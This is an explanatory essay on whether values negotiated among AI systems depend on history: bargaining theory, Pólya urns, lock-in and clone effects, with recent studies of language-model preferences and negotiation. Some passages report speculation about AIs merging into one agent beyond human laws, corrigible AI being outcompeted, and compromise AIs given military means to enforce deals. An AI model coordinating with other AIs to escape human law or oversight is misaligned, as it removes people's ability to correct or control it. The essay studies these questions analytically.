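# Path dependence in values negotiated among many AI systems

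## Negotiated values among AI systems: the basic ideas

Negotiated values are the priorities that a group of AI systems would act on if its members began with different goals and settled their differences by bargaining, voting or merging. The subject draws on bargaining theory, social choice theory (the study of how to combine many individuals' preferences into one decision) and a smaller body of writing about advanced AI. Its central question is whether the result would depend only on what the members want and which options they have, or also on who took part, the order in which they dealt with one another, how much power each had, and luck. No AI systems have yet negotiated a shared set of values in the sense the theory describes. The theorems concern idealised agents, and experiments with present-day systems measure simpler things, such as prices and opinions.

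In a simple example, three AI systems together control a region's land and electricity. One works to advance scientific research, another to preserve wild habitats, and the third to produce cheap goods. Each is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, either its own or those of someone it represents. The three could fight over the region and lose whatever the fight destroys. They could stay separate and trade. Or they could build a single successor, called a merged agent, and hand over everything they control to it so that it serves all three goals. The shared set of priorities it acts on is called a value mixture. Before the three can negotiate how much weight each goal gets in the mixture, they need a way to measure what each of them stands to gain.

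### Utility functions, efficiency and the disagreement point

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) name two conditions that make this possible for a fixed list of outcomes. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, either preferring one or finding them equally good, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Bargaining theory also needs the utility function to cover risk, so that the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the habitat agent assigns 0 to losing every habitat, 1 to saving them all, and 0.7 to saving the wetlands alone. It is then indifferent between saving only the wetlands for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of saving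 every habitat and a 30% chance of losing them all.

If a function u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a, as Nash (1950) points out in *The Bargaining Problem*. Utilities of 5, 12 and 15 therefore describe the same habitat agent as 0, 0.7 and 1. This means we can't tell from these numbers whether the habitat agent gains more from a deal than the research agent does.

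An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. Suppose the research agent holds a wetland and the habitat agent holds desert suited to solar panels for research computers. A swap would help both, so the starting position is not efficient. Efficiency rules out little besides this kind of waste. Giving the whole region to the research agent is efficient, for example, because any change would make that agent worse off.

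The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. For the three AI systems, it might be the expected result of a fight or of carrying on separately. This rules out some deals, because no party has a reason to accept one worth less to it than its disagreement point. There is usually still a wide range of efficient deals left, which differ in which party they favor.

### The Nash bargaining solution

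Nash looked for a rule that would pick one outcome from any two-party bargaining problem, and showed that four conditions are enough to fix it. The outcome must be Pareto efficient. If the problem looks the same from both sides, the two parties must do equally well (symmetry). Changing the scale of either party's utility function must make no difference to the outcome (scale invariance, which Nash built into the set-up and did not list as an assumption). Finally, if the parties would settle on some outcome, then taking away other options that they would have passed over must leave the settlement where it was (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Only one rule meets all four. It selects, from the feasible outcomes that leave neither party below its disagreement point, the one that maximises

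(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. The rule maximises the product of the two gains.

In the simplest case, two parties divide one unit of something. Each party's utility equals its share, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the first takes x, the product of their gains is x(1 − x). A 60–40 split makes that 0.24, and an 80–20 split makes it 0.16. An equal split gives the highest possible value, 0.25, so each party gets half. Now suppose the first party would still get 0.4 without a deal. The product becomes (x − 0.4)(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.7. Each party gains 0.3 over what it would have had without a deal, but the first party's share is more than twice the second's.

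To prove this, we set both parties' disagreement utilities to zero and rescale their utility functions so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree to toss a suitably weighted coin between it and (1, 1). That gamble is itself an available outcome, and the two parties' expected utilities from it would multiply to more than 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. Now consider a larger menu that is symmetric between the parties, contains all the original options, and has no outcome whose utilities sum to more than 2. Symmetry and efficiency require the solution there to be (1, 1). Cutting the menu back to the original options removes only outcomes the parties would not have chosen, so the solution is still (1, 1).

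In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter nine goods. Under the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the sum of the gains would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. The solution doesn't use the sum, which is meaningless because Bill's units have no relation to Jack's.

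### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Nash's rule selects one deal. A merged agent needs more than that, because it will face choices that its makers never discussed, and for those it needs a utility function of its own. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about what form such a function has to take. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions. Each individual's ranking of gambles must obey the axioms of expected utility. The overall ranking must obey them too. And the overall ranking must respect unanimity: if every individual finds gamble A at least as good as gamble B, then A is at least as good overall, and if in addition somebody strictly prefers A, then A is strictly better overall. From these conditions it follows that the overall utility function is a weighted sum of the individual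 ones:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

with every weight positive. Applied to a merged agent, this means that if it handles risk coherently and never turns down an option that all its makers prefer, it must act as though it were adding up their utilities. The number w in front of each maker's utility function is that party's bargaining weight.

Harsanyi wanted the theorem to justify utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the unweighted sum of everyone's well-being. Greaves defends him on several points but agrees with his critics that the theorem supports at most a weighted utilitarianism, in which the weights could be any positive numbers, because utility functions that come from separate individual rankings have no shared unit.

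*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves a related result for two parties, such as states, companies or a couple buying a household robot, that build a machine to act for both. A policy for the machine is Pareto efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. If the parties have different beliefs, each party's expectation must use its own probabilities, and maximising a fixed weighted sum of the utility functions no longer guarantees efficiency. Weights of 99 to 1 meet the condition just as equal weights do, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which of the efficient policies the parties should choose.

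The weights therefore have to come from somewhere else, and a bargaining solution is one candidate. At the Nash outcome, the implied weights are inversely proportional to the parties' gains, so they are 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack. A machine that used these weights would give the ball to Jack, since 1 × 1/5 is more than 2 × 1/12, and would leave Bill the box, which is worth 4 to him and 1 to Jack. It would allocate all nine goods as Nash's solution does. But the weights depend on who owned what at the start and which goods were available, as well as on the two men's tastes. A merged agent that kept these weights permanently would let the circumstances of one trade affect every later decision.

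### The values handshake

Writers on advanced AI have long discussed merging. In a 2008 mailing list message, *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared cooperation among AIs with cooperation among corporations. Corporations that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each side knows things the other does not. Corporations that merge avoid some of this but take on agency costs, the continuing expense of keeping managers and staff working towards the owners' aims. Dai argued that AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, checking once, during construction, that it would do so, and then transferring all their information and assets to it. Dai thought that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Minds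 that could not merge but could rewrite themselves might instead all adopt the same combined utility function, though Dai suspected that this process would stall at two blocs, with no third party left for both to trust.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea, under the name "values handshake", in his essay *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet. Both predict that the paperclip AI would have, say, a 60% chance of winning a war. Fighting would waste resources on weapons, leave the winner exposed to third parties, and risk scorched-earth reprisal by the loser. So the two AIs rewrite themselves as one agent devoted to paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander thought this had an advantage even over a peace treaty that divides the universe,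 since the merged agent can use each resource for whichever product it suits best. He assumed that the shares would follow strength, which bargaining theory does not guarantee.

Participants in the surrounding forum discussions suggested that the two sides would bargain over the design of a merged system, build it where both could watch, gradually transfer resources to it, and then shut down the originals. Critics objected that an agent with a hidden military advantage must reveal it to get credit for it in the bargain, and that revealing the advantage may destroy it. Defenders answered that the other side could commit in advance to a larger concession if an agreed check confirmed the advantage, but the check seems to need the kind of trusted, neutral mechanism that the merger was supposed to create.

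Dai later drew two consequences in a forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live safely beside far more capable machines if shared laws kept the peace between them. Dai replied that agents that can merge do not need laws among themselves, so humans could not rely on laws to protect them. The second consequence concerns corrigible AI, which lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or was corrigible in a different way, so it might lose out to AIs that coordinate more freely.

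### Adding utilities that have no common scale

An obvious objection to the handshake is that two utility functions can't be combined, because they have no common scale. This is a real difficulty, as in the paperclip story. Suppose that a gram of steel makes one paperclip or one thumbtack, and that a merged agent maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks. It will turn all the steel into paperclips, since each gram then scores 0.6 instead of 0.4. Now suppose the thumbtack AI counts ten points for each thumbtack instead of one. Its preferences haven't changed, but with the same weights the merged agent now turns all the steel into thumbtacks. Weights of 60–40 therefore have no fixed meaning until the units are fixed. They are also different from a 60–40 division of the steel, which the parties would have to write into the agreement separately or reach by a lottery.

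The agents do not need a common scale to bargain. Multiplying one party's utility by ten multiplies every Nash product by ten, so the outcome with the largest product does not change. If neither AI has a fallback, the two divide the steel equally, whatever scale each uses for its utility. They can work out weights that match the deal afterwards, in any units they like.

This answers the objection as far as it concerns what agents could agree on. It doesn't settle whether the deal is fair or which rule they would use, since Nash's is not the only rule that works without a common scale. In the 1970s Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which drops the independence condition and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the first party can gain anything up to 1, and the second party's gain starts at 1 and falls by half a unit for each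 unit the first party gains. Nash's solution gives the first party 1 and the second 0.5, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives both two-thirds. The goals, options and fallbacks are the same in both cases, so two agents could know all of these perfectly and still disagree about which rule to use.

### How language models differ from the agents in the theorems

Nash acknowledged that his model idealises the bargainers. It assumes that they are highly rational, can compare their own desires accurately, have equal bargaining skill, and fully know each other's tastes. Today's AI agents mostly run on large language models, and it is unclear whether these have utilities that could go into his formula. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a 2023 forum question, raised this doubt. If AIs turn out to have no explicit utility functions, talk of merging their utility functions is little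 better than talk of merging those of humans, and reading another AI's code may be about as informative as looking at a person's brain scan.

The best evidence that language models have something like a utility function comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

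In a stricter test, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found less coherence. It took 100 of those outcomes and built a seven-step ladder from each, with every step adding more of what made the outcome attractive. Models then compared each step with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent agent should choose a higher step at least as often as a lower one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting curves rose without a dip. The share ranged from 10.1% for a model with no training beyond the initial text prediction to 80.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The standard is demanding, since one small dip fails a whole curve, and most curves did trend upwards. However, when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so misreading doesn't explain the dips. Coherence did not rise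 steadily with model size, and the middle model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family was more coherent than the largest. Letting a model reason before answering raised the share of curves without a dip by between 17 and 33 percentage points.

With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. This breakdown by subject is the most relevant result for negotiated values, because people disagree deeply about religion and personal freedom, and agents with different values would have the most to negotiate on those subjects.

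A good fit would still not show that a model pursues what it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work came out best. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models had room to do better. The finding concerns effort on a task, and a model that works no harder for an outcome might still hold out for it in a negotiation. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier work in which measured preferences were consistent with a model's advice on donations and with what it refused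 to do. But in Nash's theory, one utility function governs everything an agent does, and nobody has shown that this is true of a language model.

Language models can bargain with one another. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models playing a buyer and a seller, who had to agree on a quantity and a payment when only the buyer had private information about demand. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game's theoretical equilibrium. When both sides used the same company's models, the buyer received 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The largest influence was the patience that the prompt assigned to each side, meaning how little its payoff shrank with each round of delay. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares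 that the design could explain. In theory, the more patient bargainer should do better, but there is no theoretical reason why the company that trained the model should matter when the payoffs and patience are the same.

Experiments of this kind can measure how the division of a given payoff shifts with the model, the role and the wording of the instructions, and unlike historical cases they can be repeated thousands of times. They are also closer to practice than the theorems. Liang and Xu point to Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings and the more capable agents got better prices. But these experiments cannot show what would happen to a model's own values in a negotiation, because none are at stake. The employees owned the goods in Project Deal, and in Liang and Xu's game the prompt supplies the payoff formula, so the same model can bargain for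 the buyer in one run and for the seller in the next.

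## What path dependence means, and how to test for it

A value mixture is path-dependent if it depends on the history of the process that produced it, and not only on the parties' values and options. Suppose the research and habitat agents from the earlier example have built a merged agent to run their land but couldn't agree on how much weight each goal should get, so they let a series of disputes over particular plots settle the weights. The mixture is path-dependent if one series would leave research with most of the weight and another would leave habitat with most of it, even though the goals and the land are the same in both.

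### Keyboards and competing technologies

The idea of path dependence comes from economic history. David (1985) calls a sequence of changes path-dependent when remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* is the layout of the modern keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. Other designs soon removed the jamming problem, but touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s, developed on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. By 1905 the main makers of rival machines offered QWERTY too.

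The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story. Puffert's *Path Dependence* recounts that they showed David's evidence for a better keyboard, the Dvorak, came from dubious experiments, and that they cited studies putting its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. This weakens the claim that the market chose badly, but leaves open whether accident determined the outcome. Whether a value mixture is a bad outcome is also a separate question from whether it arose by accident. A 70–30 mixture and a 30–70 mixture could both be Pareto efficient, and the research and habitat agents would still care a great deal which one they got.

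W. Brian Arthur set out a model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and later in a much-cited article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B, with half preferring each. In Puffert's numerical version, an adopter with no predecessors gets a payoff of 10 from the technology it prefers and 8 from the other, and each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already chosen it. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, so everybody chooses A from then on. The same group can therefore end up with either technology, depending on who arrives early. If the payoffs fell with use instead, new adopters would turn to whichever technology was behind, and the market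 would settle at about half each in any order of arrival.

### The Pólya urn

David compared the keyboard contest to a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory. Suppose the merged agent keeps an urn with one research token and one habitat token. For each dispute, it draws a token at random and decides for that side. It then puts the token back with another of the same kind. Research's weight in the mixture is its share of the tokens, so each win for research makes another more likely.

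Research has a 1/2 chance of winning the first dispute. If it does, the urn holds two research tokens and one habitat token, and research has a 2/3 chance of winning the second. If it wins again, the urn holds three research tokens and one habitat token. Habitat then has a 1/4 chance of winning the third, which would bring the urn to three and two, giving research a weight of 3/5. The probability of this history is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. If habitat's one win had come first or second, the final urn and the probability would be the same.

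Research therefore has a 3/12, or 1/4, chance of winning exactly two of the three disputes. Its chance of winning all three is also 1/4 (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), and by symmetry so are its chances of winning one and of winning none. After three disputes, its weight is therefore equally likely to be 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 or 4/5. For any number of disputes, every possible number of wins is equally likely. As the urn fills up, research's weight settles at a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

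### Order, totals and the present state

The social scientist Scott Page pointed out that the order of the draws makes no difference to the Pólya urn, which writers often use as their model of path dependence. His *Path Dependence* (2006) separates three ways in which the past can affect what happens next.

A process is *state-dependent* if the next outcome depends only on which of a fixed, finite number of states the process is in now. For example, if the two agents took turns winning disputes, we would only need to know who won the last one to predict who would win the next.

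A process is *phat-dependent* (Page's anagram of "path") if the next outcome depends on which events have happened but not on their order. The Pólya urn is phat-dependent because the chance of drawing each color depends only on how many times each color has been drawn.

Page calls a process *path-dependent* when the order of past outcomes can matter as well as the outcomes themselves. In one of his examples, the Burden of History process, past wins gain weight as they age. Each side starts with one token, and after three disputes the first win has contributed four tokens, the second two and the third one. If research won the first two disputes and lost the third, it has 7 of the 9 tokens. If it lost the first and won the next two, it has only 4. In the long run, whoever wins the first dispute has at least half the weight.

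Most writers use "path dependence" more broadly than Page does, for any process in which history affects the result. The Pólya urn is also path-dependent in this sense, and "order dependence" is a better name for Page's narrower kind.

### When early events stop mattering

History can affect every step of a process without affecting where it ends up. Suppose the agents change the rule so that each win adds a token for the loser. Each draw still depends on earlier ones, but the weight on research now tends towards one half, regardless of who wins the early disputes. Page calls this outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence, where "equilibrium" means the long-run distribution of outcomes.

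According to the ergodic theorem, a process has only one long-run distribution of outcomes, whatever its early history, if it has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other. Anyone who claims that early accidents could fix a value mixture for good must therefore say which condition fails. The Pólya urn has infinitely many states because tokens keep accumulating. A merger that ends with the original agents shutting down would break the last condition, since there is no way back. If the parties could always reopen their agreement under the same rules, all three conditions might hold, and the effects of first-round accidents would eventually disappear. Page adds that this could take too long to matter in practice if the number of states is very large.

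Page shows that path dependence and reinforcement, the tendency of success to breed success, can each occur without the other. His example of reinforcement without path dependence is the early car industry, where electric cars at first outsold gasoline ones. Every type of car improved as its sales grew, but gasoline cars had more to gain from growth, and Page thinks they would win almost every time if history were rerun. Arthur thought that steam might have been the better technology and that gasoline owed its success to a small, temporary lead in the late 1890s. These explanations can't be tested by rerunning history.

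### Four tests

A negotiation among AI systems is easier to rerun, and an experimenter can change one thing at a time. The experimenter can therefore split the question of whether history matters into four questions, each with its own test.

| Does the mixture depend on… | Hold fixed | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| the starting population? | the goals, the resources behind each goal, the procedure | which agents take part, and how many copies of each |
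| the order of steps? | the agents, their resources, the list of issues | the sequence |
| the distribution of power? | the agents, their goals, the sequence | resources, votes or disagreement points |
| chance? | everything above | the random draws |

Changing only one thing takes some care. If the cheap-goods agent joins the other two, it brings its own land, so the population and the distribution of power both change. A cleaner test of population would split the habitat agent into two agents with the same goal and half the land each. If each agent had one vote, habitat's share of the votes would rise from a half to two-thirds, even though the goals and the total land behind each goal stayed the same.

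To test whether order matters, an experimenter could feed the same wins into an urn process in different orders. The Pólya urn would give the same weights each time, but the Burden of History process would not. If the procedure itself involves chance, the experimenter has to run each order many times and compare the spread of results. Page notes that a regression on totals, with no information about timing, can only detect phat dependence.

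To test for the effect of power, the experimenter can change only one party's disagreement point, as in the earlier example where a better fallback gave the first party a larger share under the Nash bargaining solution. To test for the effect of chance, the experimenter reruns the same process many times from the start and measures how much the results vary, as researchers have done with populations of language models.

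Population and power are starting conditions, while order and chance are part of the path. A procedure could be unaffected by order and chance and still produce a different mixture of values for every set of starting conditions. But whether something counts as a starting condition or part of the path depends on when the experiment begins. Suppose research wins the first dispute by luck and gains land that gives it more power in the second. Its advantage in the second dispute will be recorded as an effect of chance if the experiment begins with the first dispute, but as an effect of power if it begins with the second.

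### Which kinds of sensitivity are a fault

A rule that turned the whole region into a car park, whatever the agents wanted, would pass all four tests. It would also be useless, because negotiation is meant to produce a mixture that reflects the parties' values. If the habitat agent cared about deserts instead of wetlands, the result should change. Anyone who objects to path dependence therefore has to identify a feature that affects the mixture but seems irrelevant to what the mixture should be.

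Dependence on order is the easiest kind of path dependence to argue against. Page considers a decision maker who approves or rejects projects one by one and can't reverse an approval. If there is always a single best set of projects, a rule that picks different sets in different orders must miss the best one in at least one of those orders. The argument is weaker for value mixtures, because the research and habitat agents have no shared standard for what is best. Still, if an agent lost out because its issue came up late, nothing about its goals or resources would explain the loss. Social choice theorists have a formal condition on choice rules, called path independence, that rules out some order effects.

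Power is harder to classify. A strong agent may refuse any deal that ignores its strength, so it might never agree to a rule that passed the power test. Others will object that military strength has nothing to do with how good an agent's goals are. Chance is sometimes welcome, since tossing a coin for an indivisible plot gives both sides the same prospects. If the agents tossed a fresh coin for every plot, the luck would average out and each would win about half of them. In the Pólya urn, however, the luck compounds, and one lucky draw at the start raises research's expected long-run weight from 1/2 to 2/3.

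### Several equilibria and lock-in

In game theory, an equilibrium is an outcome that no party has a reason to move away from on its own. Having several equilibria makes path dependence possible but does not guarantee it. Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived. Everybody driving on the left is one equilibrium and everybody driving on the right is another, but this does not tell us which one the islanders will reach. The outcome may be path dependent, if early drivers happen to favor one side and the rest follow. A published highway code could also settle it, regardless of what early drivers did. Similarly, many divisions of the region might be stable once agreed, but two agents that always applied Nash's solution would choose the same one whatever had happened before.

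In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) call a feature of the long-run future "locked in" at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer possibilities have any real chance afterwards. They are especially concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

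In the Pólya urn, lock-in comes gradually. With 9 research tokens and 3 habitat tokens, research's long-run weight has a 95% chance of falling between about 0.48 and 0.94. With 900 and 300, the range is about 0.73 to 0.77. Path dependence can occur without lock-in. If every added token left the urn after ten disputes, the weights would always depend on recent wins, but the range of future weights would never permanently narrow. The agents could also create lock-in without path dependence by binding themselves forever to weights based on a survey of the region's wildlife. Those weights would not depend on the order of their dealings or on luck in the negotiation.

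Under an older definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, a feature is locked in when it is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires specifying who could make the change. That is awkward for a merged agent that could rewrite its own weights but whose makers designed it not to want to. They concede that their own definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

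The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape, whereas in some of the central cases the people in power could change course but never do. The word also doesn't fit well when an early event has a lasting influence on a society that keeps changing. If the United States or China became dominant after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its form of government might later change a great deal, but which country had become dominant could still matter. And since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear for lock-in to occur, MacAskill regards it as just a large amount of predictable path dependence. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily have failed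 to occur, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

MacAskill thinks several developments could make such effects likely this century. One is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as a human. Its founders could give the AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, keep copies of it in many places, and reload the original to check later versions for drift. People or digital minds might also modify themselves so that their convictions could never change. And if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, as MacAskill thinks might be true of star systems, whoever held territory at the start could keep it indefinitely.

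Finnveden and colleagues apply the first of these ideas to bargaining. Groups that disagree about values could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. That would solve the problem of trusting each other to keep the deal, but it would also preserve any influence that order, power and luck had on the terms.

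## Which agents take part, and how many copies of each

Copying a program costs very little, so an AI system that stood to gain from numbers could enter a negotiation many times over. Under the Nash bargaining solution, numbers do help. Suppose the research and habitat agents are dividing one unit of land, each agent's utility is the share that goes to its goal, and neither gets anything without a deal. With one agent on each side, each goal gets half. Now suppose the habitat agent enters as k copies. The solution maximises the product of everybody's gains, and that product now has one factor for research and k for habitat. If habitat's share is y, the product is

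(1 − y) × yᵏ

which peaks at y = k/(k + 1). Two copies get two-thirds of the land for habitat, and nine copies get 90%. The goals and the land are the same as before.

The copies get the same share of the land here whether they all want more habitat in total or each wants a plot of its own. In the second case the k + 1 parties get equal plots, so the k copies together again hold k/(k + 1) of the land. They gain because Nash's formula treats each copy as a separate party with its own power to refuse. For the same reason, two agents that bargain as one bloc can get less than they would separately, since they count as only one party.

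### Clones in voting and in AI training

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with candidates. In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition called independence of clones. Roughly, adding a near-duplicate of one candidate should not change whether a different candidate wins.

The Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot, fails this test. Suppose five agents are choosing between a laboratory and a wetland. Three prefer the laboratory, so it wins by 3 points to 2. Then a second wetland plan is added, which all five think is slightly worse than the first. The three laboratory supporters rank the plans laboratory, wetland, copy, and the other two rank them wetland, copy, laboratory. The laboratory now has 6 points, the original wetland plan has 7 and the copy has 2, so the original wetland plan wins even though no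 agent has changed its preference between it and the laboratory.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found the same weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to fit a reward function, which scores every answer. The standard algorithm ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the data, much as a Borda count would, so an answer's score depends on which other answers are in the data. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-duplicates, or clones, such as two replies that differ by a synonym, can change the scores significantly. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, and they prove that clones then make little difference. When they tested both algorithms on answers to a single prompt,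 with language models in place of human judges, adding clones changed the standard algorithm's output much more than the weighted one's.

The clones in this work are options, so a rule that meets Tideman's condition gives no protection against copied voters. If the two wetland supporters became four, they would outvote the other three in any straight contest between the two plans. If the four are people, most of us would say they should win.

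Weighting by similarity could also work for agents. If a hundred agents had almost the same goals, each might count as about a hundredth of a party. This would work even if an agent altered each of its copies slightly to disguise them. But it would also reduce the weight of a hundred unrelated agents whose owners happened to agree.

### Weights instead of a headcount

Bargaining theory has a more direct remedy, the asymmetric Nash solution. It gives each party a weight and maximises

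(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × …

Suppose research and habitat each have a weight of 1/2, and the habitat agent's k copies must share its weight equally. Each copy then has a weight of 1/(2k), and the product of their k factors is y^(1/2), the same as for a single habitat agent. Habitat therefore gets half the land regardless of the number of copies.

The parties must now agree on the weights. They could base them on the resources held for each goal. Say the research agent holds land worth 60 and the habitat agent holds land worth 40, and they could raise the total value to 120 by swapping plots. With equal weights, they split the extra 20 evenly and end up with 70 and 50. With weights of 60 to 40, they end up with 72 and 48. The research agent could defend the second result because everybody's holdings grow by the same 20%. The habitat agent could reply that the research agent's land already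 gives it a better disagreement point, so the weights count that land twice. Both arguments are consistent with bargaining theory. If the parties know in advance that resources will set the weights, they also have a reason to grab resources before the talks start, much as they had a reason to make copies under the old rule.

Weighting agents by the number of people they represent avoids that race but is hard to apply in some cases. A person with ten AI assistants should presumably count once. It is less clear how to weight a company with one owner and a million customers, or an agent that protects wild habitats and represents no people. If some AI systems came to count as people themselves, copying them would again increase their weight. Arguably it should, since nine beings with lives of their own have a stronger claim than one. But that depends on whether a copy is a new claimant or the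 same claimant listed twice, which a bargaining solution cannot settle.

### Moral theories as bargainers

Philosophers have also faced the counting problem when the bargainers are moral theories rather than agents. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) ask what someone should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. They treat each theory as a party in a negotiation and apply the asymmetric Nash solution, weighting each theory by the person's credence in it, meaning how probable the person thinks it is.

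A person can't tilt the result by listing one theory as two. If someone has a credence of 0.6 in a theory and lists it as two identical copies with 0.3 each, the two copies' factors multiply to give the original factor, so the solution is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this in favor of their approach, because a simpler rule, "follow the theory you find most probable", lacks this property. Under that rule, a theory with a credence of 0.6 beats a rival with 0.4, but loses to it once somebody divides the theory into two versions with 0.3 each.

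Credences work well as weights because they add up to 1, and dividing a theory divides its credence. Other proposals use credences to divide resources. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence, then lets the theories bargain. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who splits a donation in the same proportions. All of these proposals avoid rewarding duplicates, but they start with a fixed total that belongs to one person. A group of AI systems has no such total until its members agree on one.

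Although splitting a party has no effect in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach, splitting the agenda does. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. Jenny has equal credence in two theories. A utilitarian theory slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors the extinction work. A common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors helping the homeless. They give the four combinations these values:

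| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives both theories an expected value of 0. If she treats them as one choice, with a disagreement point of −10 for each theory, the solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which gives each theory 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious problem, because nobody can consider all of life's choices at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. It is one reason they tentatively prefer a version of the more usual approach of maximising an action's expected moral value across theories. Bargaining AI systems would face the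 same problem, because the result would depend on which issues they settled together as well as on the parties and their weights.

### When a party arrives or leaves

Copies are a special case of the more general problem of changing membership. A new AI system may appear after the others have made a deal, or one of them may leave with its share. Bargaining theorists have stated conditions for both events, and different rules satisfy them.

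One of these is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the rule of equal fractions from the first section. If m₁ is the most that party 1 could get without pushing anybody else below their disagreement point, and m₂ is the same for party 2, the rule selects the best available outcome at which

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

and so on for any further parties.

Suppose the region has one unit of land and one unit of electricity. The habitat agent wants only land. The research agent builds computing centres, which need land and electricity in equal amounts. If these are the only two agents, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both split the land equally between them. The research agent then uses half the electricity, and the other half goes unused.

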